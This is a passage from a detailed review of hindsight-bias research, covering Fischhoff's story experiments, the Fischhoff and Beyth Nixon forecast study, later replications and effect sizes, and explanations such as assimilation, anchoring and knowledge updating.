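Unlike Fischhoff, Salmen and colleagues also asked participants about their own bias. After each judgment, participants rated whether it was more like a typical foresight or hindsight judgment. Excluding midpoint ratings, when they had started with the outcome, they classed 49% of their first answers and 46% of their second as hindsight-like. Their ratings hardly changed, although their estimates had fallen by almost ten points. This is stronger evidence for Fischhoff's claim about awareness than any in his own paper.

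Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, offer a third reading, that people use the outcome because they want to. In their task, people who know the correct answer to a multiple-choice question estimate how many others will choose it. About 70% of participants thought that using the answer would make their estimates more accurate. In another study, participants first said whether they would use the answer if they had it, and only those who said yes showed hindsight bias when they got it. The researchers did not randomly assign who wanted the answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

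Their jury study provides stronger evidence on this point. Its 571 participants read about a murder case in which the main evidence was an intercepted phone call that the judge ruled inadmissible because the police had no warrant. Guilty votes fell when the judge also explained what would follow from allowing warrantless searches. Evidently, at least some jurors could disregard the call once they had a reason to.

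This reading fits Experiment 3 better than Experiment 2. Someone guessing what other students said may sensibly treat the outcome as a clue, because students are probably right more often than not. It is harder to see why someone asked what they would have said without knowing the outcome would deliberately use it, unless they weren't trying very hard. Salmen and colleagues add that people who choose to be biased should know when they are biased, but their participants mostly didn't.

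Part of the difficulty is that a researcher can't erase an outcome from a person's memory and ask again. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) could compare two language models' answers with and without information about a person's race and gender. They found that telling the models to answer as if they didn't know this information moved their answers further from the ones they gave when it was missing.

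### Replications

Two teams have repeated Experiment 2 with much larger samples and got different results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues ran what they call a very close replication with 890 participants, reported in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), and found the bias. The average effect size was d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In a second study, with 608 participants, they repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), the source of the hurricane scenario. The average d was 0.40.

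Fischhoff reported no standard deviations, so his 9.2 points can't be converted exactly to d. If his students' answers varied as much as those of the Heidelberg participants, for whom 9 points corresponded to a d of 0.36, his effect had a d of about 0.37. The true d was probably somewhat larger, since answers tend to vary less when people divide 100% among four outcomes instead of two.

The other team, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), worked in Brazil. They tested 431 people in a preregistered replication, also titled *Hindsight Bias*, and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. They also found no link between the bias and symptoms of depression. In an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons, they got a d of 0.12.

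The abstract of the preprint's first version (there are now three) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for that figure. This looks like a mistake, because an interval for d is normally almost symmetrical around the estimate, and the midpoint of this one is 0.22. Either the estimate or one of the limits is wrong. If the upper limit of 0.37 is right, the lower one should be about −0.13, and the data would be compatible with no effect. If the lower limit of 0.07 is right, the upper one should be about 0.17, and there would be a small effect. A missing minus sign doesn't quite explain the discrepancy, since the midpoint of −0.07 and 0.37 is 0.15.

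The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists three replications of Fischhoff's paper and classes two of them as failures. The second failure, Pinto (2024), is probably not independent of the Brazilian study. Both extend the replication to depressive symptoms, and Pinto's quoted result matches a sentence in the abstract by Seda and colleagues almost word for word, including the odd use of "p < 0.05" to report no significant difference. They may well be two reports of one project, so it is safer to count one success and one failure until someone shows that Pinto used separate data.

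Sample size alone is unlikely to explain the split. If the Brazilian team divided its participants among five groups, as Fischhoff's design suggests, each group had about 86 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a true d of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but a d of 0.39 only about 73% of the time. A single non-significant comparison would therefore not be very surprising if the real effect is smaller than Chen and colleagues found.

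The wider literature suggests a more modest effect. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Guilbault and colleagues averaged 252 effects from 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Those studies used many different tasks, and the average may be too high if journals were more likely to publish positive results.

The record of Chen and colleagues' senior author, Gilad Feldman, gives little reason to think they were more inclined to confirm a classic. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16 of 28 replications by Feldman's team succeeded. Those projects recruited American or British participants online. If the hindsight study did the same, the two samples differed in country and language, and a translated story about Nepal or Atlanta may give readers less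 material for an explanation.

The choice of stories may matter even more than the translation. If Fischhoff had used only the Gurkha war in Experiment 2, he would have found an average rise of about one point and might have concluded that people can ignore an ending when asked to.

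## The Nixon study: how people remembered their own forecasts, and why

Students in Fischhoff and Beyth's Nixon study had to remember forecasts they had made themselves, unlike the students in Experiments 2 and 3. On 20 February 1972, the day before President Nixon arrived in Peking, students in two Hebrew University classes estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of the China trip. Many of them did the same for his trip to the USSR in May. A third class, at the University of the Negev, forecast the USSR trip on 23 May, the day after Nixon landed in Moscow. The outcomes included a meeting between Nixon and Mao, a permanent American mission in Peking without diplomatic recognition, a joint space programme with the Soviets, and the arrest of Soviet Jews trying to speak to Nixon. Students gave each outcome a separate probability from 0 to 100%.

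Fischhoff and Beyth did not tell students that there would be a second questionnaire. They gave it between two weeks and almost eight months later, with the same outcomes in a different order, and told students to give the same probabilities as before. Anyone who could not remember a figure had to supply the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. On a last questionnaire, students marked whether they thought each outcome had happened or chose "I don't know". Asking this proved useful, because students often disagreed with each other and with the press about what had happened.

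The Gurkha experiment comes from Fischhoff's solo paper, though many readers may think it was part of this study. Eliezer Yudkowsky's widely read 2007 essay *Hindsight bias* credits it to Fischhoff and Beyth. Like Sanchirico, whom he cites, Yudkowsky also presents the result of Experiment 1 as if it came from the task in Experiment 2, where the Gurkha story produced little hindsight bias.

### Counting people

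Fischhoff and Beyth's main test counted people, regardless of how far each memory had moved. If a student believed that an outcome had happened, remembering a higher forecast than the real one counted for the hypothesis and remembering a lower one counted against it. For outcomes the student believed had not happened, the scoring was reversed. Exact recollections and "I don't know" answers counted for neither side. Students with more points for than against were classed as "hypothesis-supporting", and those with ties were excluded. Random memory errors would make about half of the students hypothesis-supporting, so the baseline for the percentages below is 50%.

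Fischhoff and Beyth left out events that happened after a forecast of 100%, and events that did not happen after a forecast of 0%, since participants could not misremember those forecasts in the predicted direction. This tilted the count slightly in favor of the hypothesis, because those cases could only have counted against it. According to Fischhoff and Beyth, there were few such cases and including them would not have changed the results much.

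The percentage of students supporting the hypothesis in each group was:

| Students | Trip | Time from forecast to recall | Events believed to have happened | Events believed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology class (29) | China | 2 weeks | 71% | 65% |
| Statistics class (26) | USSR | 2 weeks | 64% | 62% |
| Introductory psychology class (41) | China | 16 weeks | 81% | 41% |
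| The same 41 students | USSR | 16 weeks | 86% | 38% |
| Absentees who replied by post (23) | USSR | about 34 weeks | 85% | 71% |

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered higher forecasts than they had made. Only 57% generally remembered lower forecasts for events they believed had not happened, a share too close to half to rule out chance.

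The upward shift was more common after a long delay, at 84% compared with 67% after two weeks. That difference falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance (z = 1.945, compared with 1.96). Fischhoff and Beyth described the longer delays as three to six months, but the dates they gave show delays of nearly four months for one class and nearly eight for the people who replied by post.

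Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, summarized the journal version of the study in a 1978 article for intelligence analysts, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) reissued as a book chapter. His summary gives the same 84% and a total of 119 people. That total helps resolve a discrepancy in the 1974 technical report, where the methodology class on the second visit has 26 people in the text, for a total of 116, but 29 in a table, for a total of 119. The figure of 26 cannot be right, because the table classifies 28 members of that class as supporting the hypothesis or not.

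Heuer also wrote that the bias grew with time for both kinds of event. In the technical report, it grew only for events that students believed had happened. For the others, the share of supporters fell from 64% after two weeks to 51% after the longer delays.

Even that fall may have little to do with time. It comes entirely from the 41 people in the introductory psychology class, who tended to remember higher forecasts whether or not they thought the event had happened. The people who replied by post waited twice as long and still moved in the predicted direction. Without the psychology class, the figures for the other three groups are 73% for events that happened and 66% for events that did not, so most of the asymmetry disappears. However, leaving out a class after seeing its results is a bad way to test a hypothesis.

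Fischhoff and Beyth offered several explanations for the asymmetry. News that something did not happen may make less of an impression, or may go unreported. Observers had expected more concrete results from the trips, so students may have remembered being surprised by what failed to happen. There was also a real possibility in February that the trips would fall through, and students who later forgot that doubt might remember all their forecasts as higher than they were. These explanations are plausible, but none explains why the psychology class behaved so differently from the absentees, some of whom belonged to that class and had made their forecasts on the same day.

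### How an original 20% became 61%

To get at the size of the shifts, Fischhoff and Beyth grouped the answers by original forecast, found the median recollection for each value, and fitted straight lines to the medians. With all figures in per cent, the lines were:

- Event believed to have happened: recalled forecast = 54 + 0.37 × original forecast
- Event believed not to have happened: recalled forecast = 7 + 0.63 × original forecast

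An original forecast of 20% therefore corresponds to a recollection of about 61% if the student thought the event had happened, and about 20% if the student thought it had not. For a forecast of 50%, the figures are about 73% and 39%. The first line predicts an upward shift for any forecast below about 86%, and the second a downward shift for any forecast above about 19%.

Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the result with students who thought a meeting with Mao unlikely and later recalled having thought it likely. A shift from 20% to 61% would fit that description. But the lines describe medians, so they do not show how far any individual moved. Some students who wrote 20% may have remembered it exactly while others were far off. Some of the medians also rest on five or fewer judgments.

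The lines probably exaggerate the bias as well, because of regression toward the mean. Suppose a student gave 20% to an event that most of the class thought likely, and it then happened. If the student forgot the figure and estimated again without having heard any news, the new estimate would probably be higher, because the first was unusually low. The students were fairly good forecasters, so most of the events that happened were ones they had thought likely, and forgotten low forecasts for those events would tend to rise anyway. Fischhoff and Beyth noticed mild regression across all the outcomes together, and described the two separate lines as regressing toward very different averages. The count of people is less affected by regression, since fresh estimates with random errors would fall below the originals about as often as above them.

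### Beliefs, absences and missing memories

Fischhoff and Beyth could only measure what students believed had happened, not assign it, so the students' remembered forecasts may have influenced those beliefs. Students wrote down their remembered forecasts first and then said what had happened. Someone who had just written 80% and only vaguely remembered the news might have concluded that the event had probably happened. That would produce the predicted pattern even if the news had no effect on how students remembered their forecasts.

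The "I don't know" option should have reduced this problem, which is very unlikely to have arisen for something as famous as the meeting with Mao. It is more worrying for the 8.3% of answers in which students said that an event had happened but had not made the news, since they can't have learned that from a newspaper. Fischhoff and Beyth combined these answers with the publicized events because the response patterns were similar. Reversing the order of the questions would have removed the problem, but it would also have reminded students of the outcomes just before the memory test, which Fischhoff and Beyth wanted to avoid.

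Only 53% of the forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire, and even counting postal replies, about a third never took part again. Their absence may have changed the percentages, but it seems unlikely that absence alone would shift the other forecasters' memories toward the reported outcomes.

The most important gap is that nobody knows which answers were memories. Students were allowed to reconstruct forecasts they had forgotten, and they were not asked to mark which ones they had reconstructed. The results therefore don't distinguish a student who wrongly remembered writing 50% from one who had forgotten the forecast and worked out 50% afresh.

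Fischhoff and Beyth collected some evidence on reconstruction from students who had missed the first questionnaire but completed the second, 64 for the China trip and 27 for the USSR trip. These students had no forecasts to remember, so they wrote what they would have predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth compared their answers with the median forecasts of the other students and found much the same pattern, with about two-thirds giving estimates that were too high for events they believed had happened. Making a forecast had apparently done little to protect the other students from hindsight bias.

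The usual advice to write down predictions therefore works only if people go back and read them. Something similar may be true of preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions before seeing their data. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues looked at 351 people presenting conference posters and found no relation between preregistering and how expected the results later seemed (r = −.01). The presenters chose whether to preregister, so this is weak evidence about the effect of preregistration.

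Heuer tried the memory test on a few CIA analysts who had made numerical forecasts. He called his effort imperfect and the results not clear-cut, but thought they tended to support the findings from the student participants.

### Surprise and learning

If people remember having expected what happened, the past will seem less surprising than it was. Fischhoff and Beyth checked this by grouping forecasts of similar probability and calculating what share of the events in each group students thought had occurred. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, 30% of the events rated at 30% would happen.

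The students' original forecasts were generally good, except that events they had rated as unlikely happened too often. Students believed that 10% of the events they had rated at 0% had occurred, and 16% of those they had rated at 5%. Such surprises almost disappeared from the forecasts as students remembered them. They believed that very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had occurred. They did still remember giving very high probabilities to some events that had not happened.

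Fischhoff and Beyth gave an example of why this might matter. Someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having given it 50%. That person may decide to prepare next time for anything with a 50% chance. But the next event of this kind will also look like a 30% chance beforehand, so they will be unprepared again. If they had remembered the 30%, they might have learned that their information was too poor to rule such events out, and that they needed plans that allowed for surprises. Wohlstetter reached the same conclusion about Pearl Harbor.

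Fischhoff and Beyth conjectured that distorted memories of forecasts harm learning. They wrote that "a causal link has not been established", and they did not have the students forecast again to see whether those with the most distorted memories improved the least. In a footnote, they admitted to assuming that people must be at least partly conscious of what they learn from experience. They doubted that forecasters need only sound current beliefs and can do without an accurate memory of their old ones, partly because they thought that people's beliefs after the event were usually not sound either.

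### Why memory moves toward the outcome

Fischhoff's own explanation was assimilation, in which people immediately merge an outcome with what they already know, changing the meaning of the earlier facts. Fischhoff and Beyth added that facts that do not fit the resulting explanation tend to be "forgotten, deemphasized, or reinterpreted". For instance, a harsh statement from Peking before the trip might look like bargaining once the visit had gone well. Someone trying to recall an old forecast would then unknowingly consult a changed set of facts.

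A second possibility, which Fischhoff raised in the subtitle of his 1974 account, "Thinking Backward?", is that people start from the outcome and look for a path that leads to it. They would do this when asked for an answer, so someone who set the outcome aside and reasoned forward might avoid the bias. Assimilation, by contrast, happens as soon as people learn the outcome, and its effect lasts. The relevance judgments in the story experiments fit both explanations, since students made them with the outcome in front of them. The Heidelberg experiment, in which estimates fell once the outcome was no longer on the page, is hard to reconcile with a permanent change, unless the participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

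Fischhoff and Beyth proposed anchoring and adjustment as an explanation for the Nixon results. People who estimate this way start from a convenient value, the anchor, and usually adjust it too little. Students might have tried to recover their February state of mind and only partly succeeded, or they might have started with how likely the outcome seemed now and lowered the figure a little. Either way, the remembered forecast should lie between the original forecast and the person's present estimate. Someone who originally said 30%, now thinks 70% and gets halfway back will report 50%. Fischhoff and Beyth did not collect present estimates, so they could not check this prediction.

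Anchoring is compatible with assimilation, since assimilation would explain why the present estimate has changed and anchoring why people cannot get away from it.

### Is the old judgment still there?

Heuer concluded from assimilation that once people have restructured their view of a situation, they have virtually no way to reconstruct the old one accurately. He allowed that they may remember a precise judgment if not much time has passed.

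Later researchers gave a larger role to people's surviving memory of their original answers. Reviewing this work in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, Kreis (2025) distinguishes recollection bias, in which the new information interferes with retrieving the old answer, from reconstruction bias, in which a person cannot retrieve the old answer and works out a new one under the influence of the truth. Kreis concludes that reconstruction causes most of the distortion. An early Fischhoff study, reported by Heuer, fits this conclusion. About 320 people answered general-knowledge questions and later saw some questions with the correct answers marked. They exaggerated how much they had known, and they did so more for questions they had never answered, where they had no old answer to retrieve.

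Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, in a paper also titled *Hindsight Bias* (2000), proposed that people reconstruct judgments they have forgotten. When people learn a correct answer, they update the knowledge behind their original judgment. If they later forget the judgment, they make it again with the updated knowledge and come closer to the correct answer. On this account, hindsight bias is a by-product of learning. The explanation is close to assimilation, but the three researchers saw the change as useful and left open whether the original answer is still in memory.

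Groß, Kreis and colleagues, in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (2023), tested the idea by asking participants to estimate the populations of a set of countries, showing them some figures, and then asking them to recall their estimates. Some participants saw the true populations of the same countries. Others saw the populations of different countries, which gave them a sense of how large populations usually are but no direct information about the countries they had judged. Both groups remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and made better estimates for new countries. A third group saw the correct numbers for the original countries with a false label, such as film budgets. Their memories did not shift, and their new estimates did not improve.

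Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, repeated this experiment with the sugar content of food and 300 participants. One group learned, for example, that an 85-gram kiwi contains 8 grams of sugar. Another saw the same 8 as the longitude of Basel. The average changes in error, in grams, were as follows, with negative numbers meaning closer to the truth:

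| What participants saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar in the same foods | −2.9 | −6.6 |
| Sugar in other foods | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| The same numbers as longitudes | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| An unrelated text | +1.1 | −0.9 |

Both improvements were clear in the first two groups, but there was no good evidence of change in the last two. This counts against the crudest form of anchoring, in which a number biases memory merely by being recent. The result is less of a problem for Fischhoff and Beyth's version, in which the anchor is the person's present understanding. Kreis and colleagues add that irrelevant numbers might have more influence if each one came just before the estimate it could affect.

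Updating cannot be the whole explanation. If participants had simply judged the foods again with better knowledge, their recalled estimates should have improved as much as their new ones, but they improved much less. Kreis suggests that people also use what they remember of their first answer, or of how inaccurate they had been. The exact recollections, which the researchers removed before calculating the changes above, also support this. Participants who had learned the true values for the same foods still reproduced 35% of their original estimates exactly, compared with 40% in the group that read an unrelated text. Some of those matches must be luck, but learning the true values had clearly not erased participants' memory of their original answers.

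It is uncertain how far this applies to Nixon's trips. People can learn what a typical population looks like from a list of populations, but they can learn only a little about the chances of a joint space programme from a meeting with Mao. If students were updating in 1972, those who learned that the visits had gone well should also have shifted their remembered forecasts for outcomes they had heard nothing about. Students answered "I don't know" for those outcomes, and Fischhoff and Beyth scored these answers as irrelevant.

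Participants in the newer studies became better at estimating while misremembering their earlier estimates, so hindsight bias does not stop people from learning facts. Fischhoff and Beyth worried instead that it would keep people from learning how uncertain they had been and how often to expect surprises. Kreis accepts that the bias may still do this harm, which neither experiment tested.
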